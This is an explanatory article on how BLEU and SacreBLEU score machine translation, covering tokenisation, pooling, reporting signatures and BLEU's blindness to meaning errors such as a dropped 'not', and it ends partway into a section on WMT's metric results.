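# BLEU and SacreBLEU as measures of translation quality, and how small score changes can hide targeted behaviour

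## How BLEU scores a set of translations

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is a score for machine translation. It measures how many word sequences a system's output shares with human translations of the same text, across a whole collection of sentences, and gives the result as a single number from 0 to 100 points. BLEU's original scale ran from 0 to 1, so 0.25 on that scale is 25 points today. The standard program for computing BLEU is SacreBLEU. Developers often treat a change of less than half a point as no real change, but how safe that is depends on how the score is calculated.

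People who build translation systems often change them by adding training data, shrinking the model to make it cheaper to run, or altering how it picks words. After each change, they need to know whether the translations got better, got worse or stayed the same. They can ask human readers, but that is slow. *BLEU*, a July 2002 conference paper from IBM by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, put the time for a human evaluation at weeks or months, while developers had to judge changes daily. It offered its score as an understudy for the human judge. The score still requires human work, but *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) explained that this work moves from judges to professional translators, who do it once. Scoring another system then takes seconds.

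### Test sets and references

Those translators produce reference translations, the human versions against which a program compares the machine's output. A test set is a fixed collection of source sentences with their references. Each score is for one language pair, a source and a target language in a fixed direction, so English to Czech and Czech to English get separate scores. The distinction matters most for a multilingual model, which translates between many languages. Meta AI's M2M-100 handles 100 languages, which makes 9,900 possible pairs.

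Translation researchers often use two families of test sets. One comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition where research groups translate newly released texts and human judges assess the results. The 2026 competition covered 23 language pairs, including Czech to German and English to Northern Sámi (WMT, 2026). The other family, FLORES, is used to test multilingual models. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced it as 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professional translators had translated into 101 languages. The current version, FLORES+, covers more than 200 languages, according to Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*. Because every language has the same sentences, any language can serve as the source and any other as the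 reference.

Human judgements are still scarce. In July 2026 WMT dropped English to Korean from a companion task on automatic scoring because the organisers could not obtain human ratings for it. Reference translations can also be missing or flawed. The organisers of the 2026 competition announced that many language pairs would have no human reference, so BLEU cannot be used for those pairs. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had people assess FLORES+ in four languages, and many of the translations fell below the dataset's stated 90% quality standard.

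During development, teams usually test their translation systems on an old test set. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts several translations of each passage and then picks one. Before entering the task, the team compared two ways of picking on the 2025 test set and kept the better one. BLEU was made for this kind of comparison, in which the source sentences and references stay fixed and only the system changes.

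### Counting matches

A program first splits both texts into tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. The splitting rules affect the score, and SacreBLEU standardizes them. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. "The cat sat down" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. BLEU is based on how many of the output's n-grams also appear in a reference, at any position in the sentence.

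Papineni and colleagues illustrated the idea with two English translations of one Chinese sentence and three references. The good translation opens with "It is a guide to action" and goes on to say that the military obeys the party. The bad one contains "the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook". In the good translation, 17 of the 18 words and 10 of the 17 two-word sequences occur in at least one reference. In the bad one, 8 of the 14 words and 1 of the 13 two-word sequences do. Word pairs therefore separate the two translations much more than single words do.

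Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match a reference. Plain precision can be high even for a bad translation. Suppose the output is "the the the the the the the" and one reference is "The cat is on the mat." Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clipped the counts, so that an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often. "The" occurs twice in that reference, so only two of the seven copies count as matches and the precision is 2/7.

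The same rule applies to longer sequences. Single-word matches mostly show whether the output has the right content, which translation researchers call adequacy. Longer matches also depend on word order, so they give some indication of fluency. In an early trial on 127 source sentences with four references each, BLEU's inventors compared a good human translator with a poor machine system. The human had higher precision at every length from one to four words, and the gap widened with length.

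### Combining the precisions

Papineni and colleagues combined the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. In a plain average, the single-word precision would dominate, because long matches are much rarer than short ones and precision falls roughly exponentially as n rises. With a geometric mean, cutting the 4-gram precision by a tenth lowers the mean as much as cutting the 1-gram precision by a tenth, even though far fewer matches are involved. They stopped at n = 4 because that gave the best agreement with their English-speaking judges, though stopping at 3 or 5 did about as well.

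Precision has a second weakness: even with clipping, it can give a perfect score to an output that is far too short. A system that outputs only "of the" for the Chinese sentence above scores 2 out of 2 on words and 1 out of 1 on word pairs, because the two words appear together in a reference. The usual remedy is to also measure recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, but with several references this can reward bad translations. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do", which is a worse translation than any of the three.

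Papineni and colleagues dealt with length directly, through a factor they named the brevity penalty. Let c be the total length of the output in tokens and r the total length of the references. Where a sentence has several references, the one closest in length to the output counts towards r, so a 12-word translation loses nothing if the references have 12, 15 and 17 words. If c is greater than r, the penalty factor BP is 1 and has no effect. Otherwise

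BP = exp(1 − r/c)

which is 1 when the lengths are equal and shrinks towards 0 as the output gets shorter. The whole score is then

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where pₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of n tokens, the sum runs from n = 1 to 4, and each weight wₙ is 1/4. Taking the average of the logarithms and then the exponential is simply a way of writing the geometric mean. The definition has lasted: the appendix of *Languages Still Left Behind* gives the same formula, with the same four lengths and equal weights, for scores from a 2025 version of SacreBLEU.

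### A test set of 1,000 sentences

Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, and the machine translation and single reference for each sentence are both 25 tokens long. A 25-token sentence contains 24 two-token sequences, 23 three-token sequences and 22 four-token sequences. In this example, the matches after clipping add up as follows.

| Sequence length | Matches | Sequences in the output | Precision |
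|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 15,000 | 25,000 | 60% |
| 2 tokens | 8,400 | 24,000 | 35% |
| 3 tokens | 5,060 | 23,000 | 22% |
| 4 tokens | 3,080 | 22,000 | 14% |

The product of the four precisions, 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.22 × 0.14, is 0.006468, and its fourth root is 0.284. The output and references have the same total length, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 28.4. A plain average of the precisions would be 32.75, and nearly half of that would come from single words.

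The geometric mean makes BLEU most sensitive to changes in the lowest precision. If the output lost only 220 of its four-token matches, the four-token precision would drop from 14% to 13% and BLEU from 28.4 to 27.8. If it instead lost only 250 single-word matches, the single-word precision would drop from 60% to 59% and BLEU by only about 0.1. Real errors rarely affect matches of just one length, since a wrong word in the middle of a matching stretch also breaks the longer sequences around it.

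If the output is 5% too short, with 23,750 tokens instead of 25,000, and all four precisions are unchanged, then r/c is 1.053, the brevity penalty is exp(−0.053), or 0.949, and BLEU falls to 26.9. If the output is instead 5% too long and the extra tokens add no new matches, every denominator in the table grows and BLEU again falls to 26.9, so long output needs no separate penalty.

### Why the counts are pooled

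Each row of the table has one total for matches and one for sequences. The program looks for matches sentence by sentence, adds up the counts over all 1,000 sentences, and only then divides. It never scores a single sentence, so BLEU is not an average of sentence scores. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) described each pooled precision as a "word-weighted average" of the sentence precisions in the first version of *Bleu*, an IBM research report from September 2001. A sentence of 40 words therefore has about four times the influence of a sentence of 10.

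BLEU pools the sentences in a set, so its score can differ from the average of the individual sentence scores. Some current research confuses the two. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a critical study of automatic scores for interpreting, describes BLEU as that average. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, includes a small example that shows the difference. It is part of the Natural Language Toolkit, a widely used Python library. The example scores two sentences together. The good translation from the Chinese example has 18 words and scores 50.5 by itself, while the other sentence has 11 words and scores 74.0. Their average is 62.2, but the pooled score is 59.2 because the longer sentence has the lower score and carries more weight.

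On real data, the gap between pooled and averaged scores can be larger and in the opposite direction. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), the account of an entry in an Indian government AI competition, reports both scores for its English translations of recordings. The four pooled precisions were 59.6, 27.5, 13.6 and 8.6%, giving a BLEU of 20.9. The average of the BLEU scores for each file was 16.6. Two teams with identical output could publish scores more than four points apart if one pooled and the other averaged.

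Papineni and colleagues pooled the lengths because averaging a separate brevity penalty for each sentence would penalize short sentences too heavily. A four-word output with a five-word reference would get a factor of 0.78, while a 24-word output with a 25-word reference would get 0.96, though each is one word short. With pooled lengths, an output that is one word too long offsets another that is one word too short.

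BLEU's inventors also argued for using a large collection of sentences because a good translation can differ from the references in wording. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". The output is fluent and correct, but it loses matches on longer word sequences. One such difference can decide the score of a single sentence. Over hundreds of sentences, these differences affect every system in much the same way, so they should largely cancel when one compares two systems. The inventors claimed agreement with human judgement only for scores over a whole test set, and warned that scores on individual sentences would often depart from it.

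Scoring single sentences also creates an arithmetical problem, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. The bad translation of the Chinese sentence shares eight words with the references but no three-word sequence, so its BLEU is exactly 0, the same as for a string of random letters. Programs can avoid this by smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive value. One smoothing method in the Natural Language Toolkit raises the bad translation's score to 3.7, but the score depends on the method. In the 1,000-sentence example, the output has on average about three four-token matches per sentence, but matches cluster in the easy sentences, so many others would have none. Pooling avoids the zero because the count for the whole set is 3,080.

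Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) criticise pooling in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*. They found only one paper among 345 that averaged sentence scores for BLEU, and they think the field had adopted pooling by custom without testing it. They correctly point out that pooling gives long sentences more weight, though a developer has no inherent reason to care more about them. They scored 492 sets of system output from WMT's 2023 data both ways and concluded that averaged sentence scores agree much better with human ratings than pooled scores do.

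To support the second claim, Cavalin and colleagues judged each test set's pooled score against the mean pooled score of 1,000 random samples from that set. The two should be very close, since they come from the same calculation on the same pool of sentences. But across all the systems, the resampled scores averaged 43 and the ordinary pooled scores 29, and the two correlated at only 0.53. They also report that pooled scores on large test sets behaved much like scores on a single sentence. Pooling itself cannot produce a gap of that size. A mistake in computing the full-set scores seems more likely, and until somebody repeats the comparison, it is weak evidence against pooling. The argument about sentence length does not depend on this comparison.

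### How the inventors compared BLEU with human judges

A count of shared word sequences is useful only if it rises and falls with human judgments of quality. To test this, Papineni and colleagues used about 500 Chinese sentences from 40 news stories, each with five English translations. Three of the translations came from commercial machine translation systems, the fourth from a human translator who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and the fifth from a human translator who was a native English speaker. They called all five "systems". The scores below were measured against two references and are given on today's scale.

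| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Machine A | 5.3 |
| Machine B | 8.3 |
| Machine C | 9.3 |
| Human, not a native speaker of English | 19.3 |
| Human, native speaker of English | 25.7 |

The best human translator scored only 25.7, because two professionals seldom choose the same words. The same translator scored 34.7 against four references, since more references give more chances to match. A BLEU score is therefore not an absolute grade, and scores from test sets with different numbers of references are not comparable.

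Twenty people, none of them professional translators, then rated a sample of the translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native speakers of English, who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native speakers of Chinese living in the United States. A companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), gives the sample as 50 randomly chosen sentences with five translations each, or 250 items.

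BLEU correlated very highly with the average human ratings, at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The English speakers ranked all five translations in the same order as BLEU, even though they preferred machine C to machine B by only 0.114 on the five-point scale, a statistically significant difference. The companion paper extended the test to translations into English from other languages. For Arabic, the correlation was 0.98 across five systems. For French, across six systems, it was 0.94 with ratings of adequacy and 0.99 with ratings of fluency. For Spanish, across five systems, it was 0.98 with adequacy and 0.96 with fluency.

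These correlations are based on only five or six points, so they are imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.99 over five points is compatible with a true value from about 0.85 upwards, and a correlation of 0.96 with one from about 0.5 upwards. More judges or sentences would have made each point more exact but would not have added any points.

The spread of the five systems also raises the correlation. The three machines score close together, well below the two humans. A judge who could only tell human translations from machine ones, and who gave all the machines one mark and both humans a higher one, would produce marks that correlate with the five BLEU scores at 0.95. So most of the agreement in the experiment could come from the gap between human and machine translation, which in 2002 was large and obvious without a metric. BLEU also ranked all five systems in the same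 order as the English speakers did. This is better evidence, because five systems have 120 possible orders and an exact match is unlikely to be luck.

One result from the Chinese speakers' ratings fits the BLEU scores less well. These readers could not separate the two human translators, whose scores differ by 6.4 points, yet they rated machine C above machine B, where the gap is only 1.0. BLEU's inventors supposed that bilingual readers paid more attention to content than to fluency. Whatever the reason, the larger BLEU gap in this small experiment did not correspond to a larger difference in these readers' ratings.

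Papineni and colleagues knew their sample was small. In their 2001 report, they called the work an "encouraging initial study" and hoped for a larger one. To test whether the result would hold up, they measured how much the scores varied between parts of the test set and tried using fewer references. When they picked one of four references at random for each news story, the three machine translation systems kept the same ranking. They inferred that a large test set can use a single reference per sentence, provided that the references do not all come from one translator.

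The experiment supports the claim that BLEU can rank clearly different systems in the same order as readers would, at least for news text translated into English. Day to day, developers compare two versions of the same system, which may differ by a few tenths of a point, but the closest pair in the Chinese test was two separate commercial products a full point apart.

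## What SacreBLEU standardises

A difference of a few tenths of a point is meaningful only if both scores were calculated the same way. For most of BLEU's history, researchers could not assume this, because the formula leaves several choices open, programs made those choices differently, and papers often didn't report them. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured how much these choices matter and introduced SacreBLEU to standardise them.

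### Choices the formula leaves open

The number of references has a large effect on BLEU scores. WMT supplied two references per sentence for English to Finnish in 2017. Post scored the same output from an online translation service, which WMT lists only as "online-B", and got 22.04 points with one reference and 25.25 with both. Older test sets for Arabic and Chinese into English came with four references, and systems scored in the high 40s on them. Post worried that people remembered these high scores but forgot that they were computed with four references.

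Scores also depend on whether a program treats "The" and "the" as the same word. In Post's measurements, ignoring case left some scores unchanged and raised others by as much as 1.3 points. Smoothing affects scores much less, because counts pooled over a whole test set are rarely zero.

Even the name of a test set can be ambiguous. WMT's 2014 set for English to German exists in two versions. During the competition, the organisers found problems in part of the data and removed that part, which left 2,737 sentences. Afterwards they corrected the problems and released a set of 3,004. Many researchers did not know there were two versions, so their papers did not specify which they used.

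### How the text is split

The choice of tokenisation, the way text is split into tokens, caused the most trouble. Suppose the reference is "When the rain stopped, the children went out to play." and the machine's output is the same sentence without the comma. If the text is split only at spaces, which is the simplest method, the reference contains the token "stopped," with its comma attached and the output contains "stopped", so the two do not match.

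WMT's standard tokeniser, known as 13a, separates most punctuation from words. Hugging Face's *tokenizer 13a* shows its rules as code. A full stop or comma becomes a separate token unless it stands between two digits, so "3.5" stays whole. A hyphen becomes a separate token only after a digit. If the reference has "stopped," and the translation has "stopped" without the comma, 13a lets the word match, so the missing comma lowers the score less than it would if the text were split only at spaces.

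| | Split at spaces | Split by 13a |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in output and reference | 10 and 10 | 11 and 12 |
| 1-token matches | 9 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 2-token matches | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| 3-token matches | 5 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| 4-token matches | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.913 |
| BLEU | 65.8 | 74.3 |

The score rises by 8.5 points even though the translation is unchanged. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark* warns that splitting text more finely can artificially raise BLEU in this way.

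Finer splitting can also lower the score. The English side of WMT's 2017 English to German set opens with the headline "28-Year-Old Chef Found Dead at San Francisco Mall". The headline also appears on SacreBLEU's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. If that headline is the reference and a system writes "Cook" for "Chef" but gets everything else right, splitting at spaces gives eight tokens and a score of 70.7. The 13a rules split "28-Year-Old" into "28", "-" and "Year-Old", which makes ten tokens. The wrong word then appears in four of the four-token sequences instead of two, and the score falls to 65.8.

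Many of these effects cancel over a whole test set, but a good part remains. Post scored the online-B translations for 12 language pairs (English to and from Czech, German, Finnish, Latvian, Russian and Turkish) after preparing the output and references in different ways. One ran the tokeniser from Moses, an older translation toolkit, before scoring. Another also split compounds, so that "rich-text" became "rich - text". A third left all splitting of the text to WMT's own scoring script. Four of the 12 pairs show the range of results.

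| Preparation | English to Russian | English to Turkish | German to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses tokeniser | 33.3 | 18.5 | 31.2 | 36.4 |
| Moses tokeniser and compound splitting | 33.3 | 18.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| WMT script only | 32.0 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| Largest difference | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The largest difference for each of the 12 language pairs ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points and averaged about 1.0. WMT's script gave a higher score than the Moses tokeniser in nine pairs and a lower one in three, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another. Ignoring letter case widens the gap further. The same German to English translations score 31.2 with the Moses tokeniser and case counted, and 34.2 with WMT's script and case ignored. Many papers claimed progress based on gains smaller than these differences.

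Post also tested the effect of a mistake that researchers could easily make. Translation systems of the time often had a limited vocabulary and replaced every rare word with the same placeholder. If researchers did this to the references too, placeholders would match even where the original words differed. For English to Finnish, this raised the score from 22.2 to 25.4.

Post took up the subject partly because of his own mistake. An early version of his research workflow altered the references before scoring, which changed his scores by half a point, according to a footnote. A developer who treats half a point as the threshold for a real change would have had reason to investigate, but would have found no difference in the translations.

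Readers could seldom tell how a paper's BLEU scores had been calculated. Post looked at seven well-known papers and could not determine the exact configuration for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Labelling scores as "tokenized" or "detokenized" BLEU did not help much, because every BLEU calculation splits both texts into tokens. The labels only show whether the researcher split the texts beforehand or the scoring program did it.

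### What the program does

Researchers in parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, had avoided this problem for decades because they all used one scoring program with one settings file. Post wanted the same for translation. WMT already had a suitable script, but users had to wrap their text in a special file format. Another popular script required users to tokenise the text themselves. SacreBLEU gives the same scores as WMT's script but accepts plain text.

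The user names a test set and a language pair, and SacreBLEU downloads the source sentences and references. The user translates the source sentences and submits the output as plain text, with punctuation attached to words as in normal writing. SacreBLEU splits the output and references into tokens by the same rules, counts the matches and prints the score. The user never handles the references, so a slip like Post's cannot happen.

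SacreBLEU's documentation shows a result for English to German on the 2017 test set, with the figures needed to recalculate the score. The score is 20.8, from precisions of 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%. The output is longer than the references (62,880 tokens against 61,287), so the brevity penalty is 1.

Beside the score stands the signature, a line of text that records the settings. *Conditional Unigram Tokenization with Parallel Data* (2025), which tests a new way of splitting text for translation models, prints a typical signature in its appendix. The line starts with the name of the score, BLEU, and continues with six fields separated by vertical bars:

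| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `nrefs:1` | Each sentence has one reference. |
| `case:mixed` | Capital and small letters count as different. |
| `eff:no` | The score always uses all four sequence lengths. The alternative, meant for single sentences, leaves out lengths with no matches. |
| `tok:13a` | The program split the text by WMT's 13a rules. |
| `smooth:exp` | If a length has no matches at all, the program counts half a match for the first such length, a quarter for the next, and so on. |
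| `version:2.4.2` | The release of SacreBLEU that computed the score. |

The version belongs in the signature because SacreBLEU itself has had bugs. According to the change log on Safety CLI's *Sacrebleu* page, release 1.4.4, from March 2020, fixed a bug that limited smoothing to sequences of three or more tokens. That could change scores for single sentences or very small test sets, but would hardly affect a set of a thousand sentences.

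The example signature in Post's paper included the test set and language pair, but the current format omits both, even when the user has selected them by name. Scores on the two versions of WMT's 2014 test set would therefore have identical signatures, so a paper still has to name the version in its text. The signature also doesn't show whether SacreBLEU downloaded the references or the user supplied them, so a user who alters the references can still produce a misleading score with an ordinary signature.

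The name SacreBLEU alone is an even weaker guarantee, since other software has its own versions of the calculation. Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score* documents one for a widely used machine learning library. That version follows SacreBLEU's method but has smoothing off by default, and it returns a number from 0 to 1 with no signature.

### The current version

SacreBLEU was first released in October 2017, and the release list on piwheels' *sacrebleu* page gives the newest version as 2.6.0, from 12 January 2026. By default, SacreBLEU computes BLEU with mixed case, exponential smoothing and the 13a tokeniser. It can also estimate how far a difference between two systems' scores might be due to chance.

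The 13a rules suit languages that put spaces between words. In Chinese and Japanese, which do not, 13a can turn a whole clause into a single token, which matches only if the system reproduces the clause exactly. SacreBLEU therefore has other tokenisers. It makes every character a token for Chinese and uses programs that find word boundaries for Japanese and Korean. In a Japanese example from its documentation, the same output scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with the Japanese tokeniser. SacreBLEU picks the right tokeniser if the user states the language pair, but it does not detect the language from the text. A user who supplies only two files and forgets the setting would get 2.1, though `tok:13a` in the signature would reveal the mistake.

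Writing a tokeniser for every language is impractical. Burmese and Khmer, for example, are written without spaces between words, and *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022), a study of how to shrink Meta's 200-language translation model, notes that BLEU programs have no tokeniser for most such languages. *FLORES-101* proposed spBLEU, which uses a single tokeniser trained on text from all 101 languages, with extra weight given to languages with little text. The tokeniser has a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces, some whole words and some fragments, and can split any sentence without the language being specified. spBLEU then calculates ordinary BLEU on these pieces instead of words.

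A piece-based score gives partial credit that a word-based score does not. If the tokeniser cuts "translated" into "translat" and "ed", an output with "translates" can still match the first piece. This changes the score, so an spBLEU of 25 is not comparable with a BLEU of 25.

The FLORES-101 team compared spBLEU with BLEU on translations from English to see whether the two scores rank systems the same way. The rank correlation was 0.99 for French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, but only 0.41 for Tamil. The team had no human ratings for Tamil, so this test can't show which score ranked the Tamil systems better. The high correlations mean that a developer working in the other five languages would usually get the same ranking with either score.

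The term "spBLEU" is ambiguous because SacreBLEU offers two tokenisers for it, `flores101` and `flores200`, which covers the 200 languages of a later FLORES version. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, therefore lists two spBLEU scores under separate names. The tokenisers also serve some languages better than others. *Toucan* (2024), a study of translation between African languages, found that spBLEU covered only 23 of the 43 languages in its benchmark, and introduced a tokeniser with wider coverage. Text in a language absent from the tokeniser's training data tends to break into smaller fragments, which are more likely to match by chance.

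### Counting characters

SacreBLEU also computes chrF, which compares sequences of characters and so largely avoids the question of how to find words. By default it ignores spaces and counts sequences of one to six characters. For each length it finds both precision and recall. It averages each over the six lengths, which gives P and R, and combines them as

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

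where β is 2 by default, which gives recall more weight than precision. If P is 0.6 and R is 0.4, chrF is 42.9 on the 0 to 100 scale. With the two values swapped it is 54.5. Leaving out part of the reference therefore costs more than adding text that does not belong there, and chrF needs no brevity penalty.

A wrong word ending lowers a chrF score only slightly. "Translates" and "translated" do not match as words, but they share nine of their ten letters and four of their five six-letter sequences, and the pair scores 85.9. This makes chrF useful for languages that build many forms from one stem. The chrF++ variant also counts single words and word pairs. For the English to German output that scored 20.8 in BLEU, SacreBLEU reports a chrF of 52.0 and a chrF++ of 49.0. In the signature, `nw:0` indicates plain chrF and `nw:2` indicates chrF++.

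Researchers still rely on these counts where newer methods fall short. Learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, need training data in the language being scored, and many languages have little or none. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used chrF++ from SacreBLEU as its only automatic score for Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) report in *MSLC25* that BLEU, spBLEU and chrF also served as baselines when WMT tested new metrics in 2025. They mention a proposal to give COMET, a family of learned metrics, signatures modelled on SacreBLEU's, because COMET scores also vary with the settings.

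### Comparable scores

When two scores share a signature, a test set and unmodified references, any difference between them comes from the translations. This removes an error that averaged about one BLEU point in Post's measurements, but it does not make BLEU a better measure of translation quality. Post said that the paper dealt with how people report BLEU, not how well BLEU reflects quality. A correct translation that uses different words from the references loses as many matches under SacreBLEU as under any older script.

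As part of its comparison with human judges, the FLORES-101 team scored seven English to Chinese systems that people had already ranked for WMT in 2020. The same system scored highest on both BLEU and spBLEU, but the human judges had preferred another.

A shared signature does not make BLEU scores comparable across languages. Under WMT's settings, the online-B service scored 32.0 from English into Russian and 20.1 from English into Czech. Both scores are computed correctly, and each can be compared with another system's score on the same test set. They do not show that the service translated better into Russian, because the references and the languages differ, for example in how many forms a word can take.

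## What BLEU cannot tell about a translation

Even when BLEU is calculated correctly, a translation loses the same matches whether the word that differs from the reference is a good synonym or an error that reverses the meaning. As a result, many good translations lose a lot of points, while some dangerous ones lose very few.

### Harmless and harmful differences

Suppose the reference is "Smith says the drug is not safe for children under 12." SacreBLEU splits it into 12 tokens, counting the full stop. The table shows the share of matching sequences and the score for five possible outputs. The top two are correct translations, and the other three each contain an error.

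| Output | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith says the medicine is unsafe for children under 12. | 9/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 44.1 |
| The drug is not safe for children under 12, Smith says. | 11/13 | 8/12 | 6/11 | 5/10 | 62.6 |
| Smith says the drug is safe for children under 12. | 11/11 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 74.3 |
| Smith says the drug is not safe for children under 2. | 11/12 | 9/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 82.7 |
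| Jones says the drug is not safe for children under 12. | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 90.4 |

Both correct translations score lower than all three wrong ones. The harmless paraphrase with "medicine" and "unsafe" is as long as the output that lacks "not", and each contains 38 sequences of one to four tokens. In the paraphrase, 17 of these sequences don't match the reference, compared with only 6 in the output without "not", which reverses the meaning. BLEU also can't distinguish a missing "not" from a missing comma. The sentence about the rain in the previous section, which lacked its comma, had the same counts and the same score of 74.3 as the output without "not".

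The wrong number and the wrong name lower the score even less, and the difference between them comes from their position in the sentence, not their meaning. "Jones" starts the sentence, so only one sequence of each length contains it. A wrong name in the middle would break four of the nine four-token sequences instead of one.

A second reference with "medicine" and "unsafe" would raise the paraphrase's score, but many test sets have only one reference. Over hundreds of sentences, the effects of synonym choice on two systems' scores may largely cancel out, as BLEU's inventors expected. If only one system drops a "not", the difference is real and does not cancel out, but BLEU gives it little weight, and a few such sentences hardly change the score of a whole test set.

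### Scrambled sentences and misranked systems

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They began with an output from the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, which reads "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." The output has 18 tokens, and 10 of its pairs of adjacent tokens occur in at least one of the four reference translations.

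This output has 18 words and 10 matching word pairs, so cutting it wherever a pair has no match leaves 18 − 10 = 8 pieces. BLEU ignores where in the sentence a match occurs, so reordering the pieces loses no matches. Eight pieces have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". Some outputs in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ possible orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues also point out that replacing the unmatched words "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score.

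The argument weakens as translations get closer to the references, as its authors acknowledge. For example, the output about the drug, which is missing "not", has 11 tokens, and 9 of its 10 adjacent pairs match, so it splits into only two pieces. Today's systems rarely produce jumbled sentences, and a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is a more realistic danger.

To show that BLEU also fails in practice, Callison-Burch and colleagues looked at the Arabic to English part of the NIST evaluation, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. One source sentence reported that Iran's foreign minister would boycott a conference. The judges' first choice had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The entry that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, but it had more single-word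 matches (27 against 24) and more matching word pairs (20 against 19).

Across the seven entries with available output, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores. Without the misranked entry, the figure was 87%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among alternative machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. Callison-Burch had written the system description for it, so he had an interest in showing that BLEU undervalued it. The six entries on which BLEU agreed with the judges all came from fully automatic systems of one type that had learned from the same data, and most of these systems had been tuned to raise BLEU.

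The same thing happened in an experiment with French to English translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. They weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on only 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The statistical systems probably found it easier to match the wording of the references, which came from the same parliamentary proceedings as their training data.

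### What BLEU is still good for

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, gradual changes to a single system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. Two versions of one system tend to choose the same synonyms and word order, so they miss the same matches with the reference for harmless reasons, and any difference between their scores is more likely to reflect quality.

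BLEU also needs no neural network and no payment to a model provider. Anyone can recalculate a score by hand, as in the table above, and see which words lowered it. The same output and settings always give the same score, whereas newer methods can score the same translation differently each time. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent on its latest translation models, describes an experiment in which a scoring method based on language models rated each of 651 translations ten times. On its scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation of a translation's ten scores averaged 3.3 points.

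But Callison-Burch and colleagues also listed uses for which BLEU is unsuitable, including "monitoring improvements that occur infrequently within a test corpus". The same must hold for faults that occur infrequently. A developer who compares two close versions of a system is using BLEU where it works best, but still can't rely on it to reveal a rare error.

### Metrics that learn and models that judge

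COMET-22, a widely used learned metric, starts from a neural network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. The network converts the source, the output and the reference each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even when they share no words. Further layers combine the three embeddings into a score. COMET's developers trained the network to predict people's ratings of translations, mostly from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. In principle, using "medicine" for "drug" then lowers the score only slightly, while omitting a "not" lowers it a lot.

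Other metrics omit one of these ingredients. COMETKiwi compares the output with the source alone, without a reference. BERTScore needs no human ratings. It matches each output token to the reference tokens with the most similar embeddings, then computes precision and recall from those similarities.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the source, the translation and written instructions, and returns a score. WMT's organisers tested 12 such models in 2025 with one standard prompt, without examples or extra training. Judges can also explain their scores. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues' *CompactQE* uses a single prompt to get a score, a list of marked errors, suggested corrections and a fully corrected translation from relatively small open models. Tencent's method has a judge mark each error with its type and severity before giving a score, and averages the scores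 of two different judges.

### BLEU's standing at WMT

WMT tests metrics every year by comparing their scores with human ratings. Its 2022 report, which *FiRE* (2026) cites, was subtitled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust", but later results have been less one-sided.

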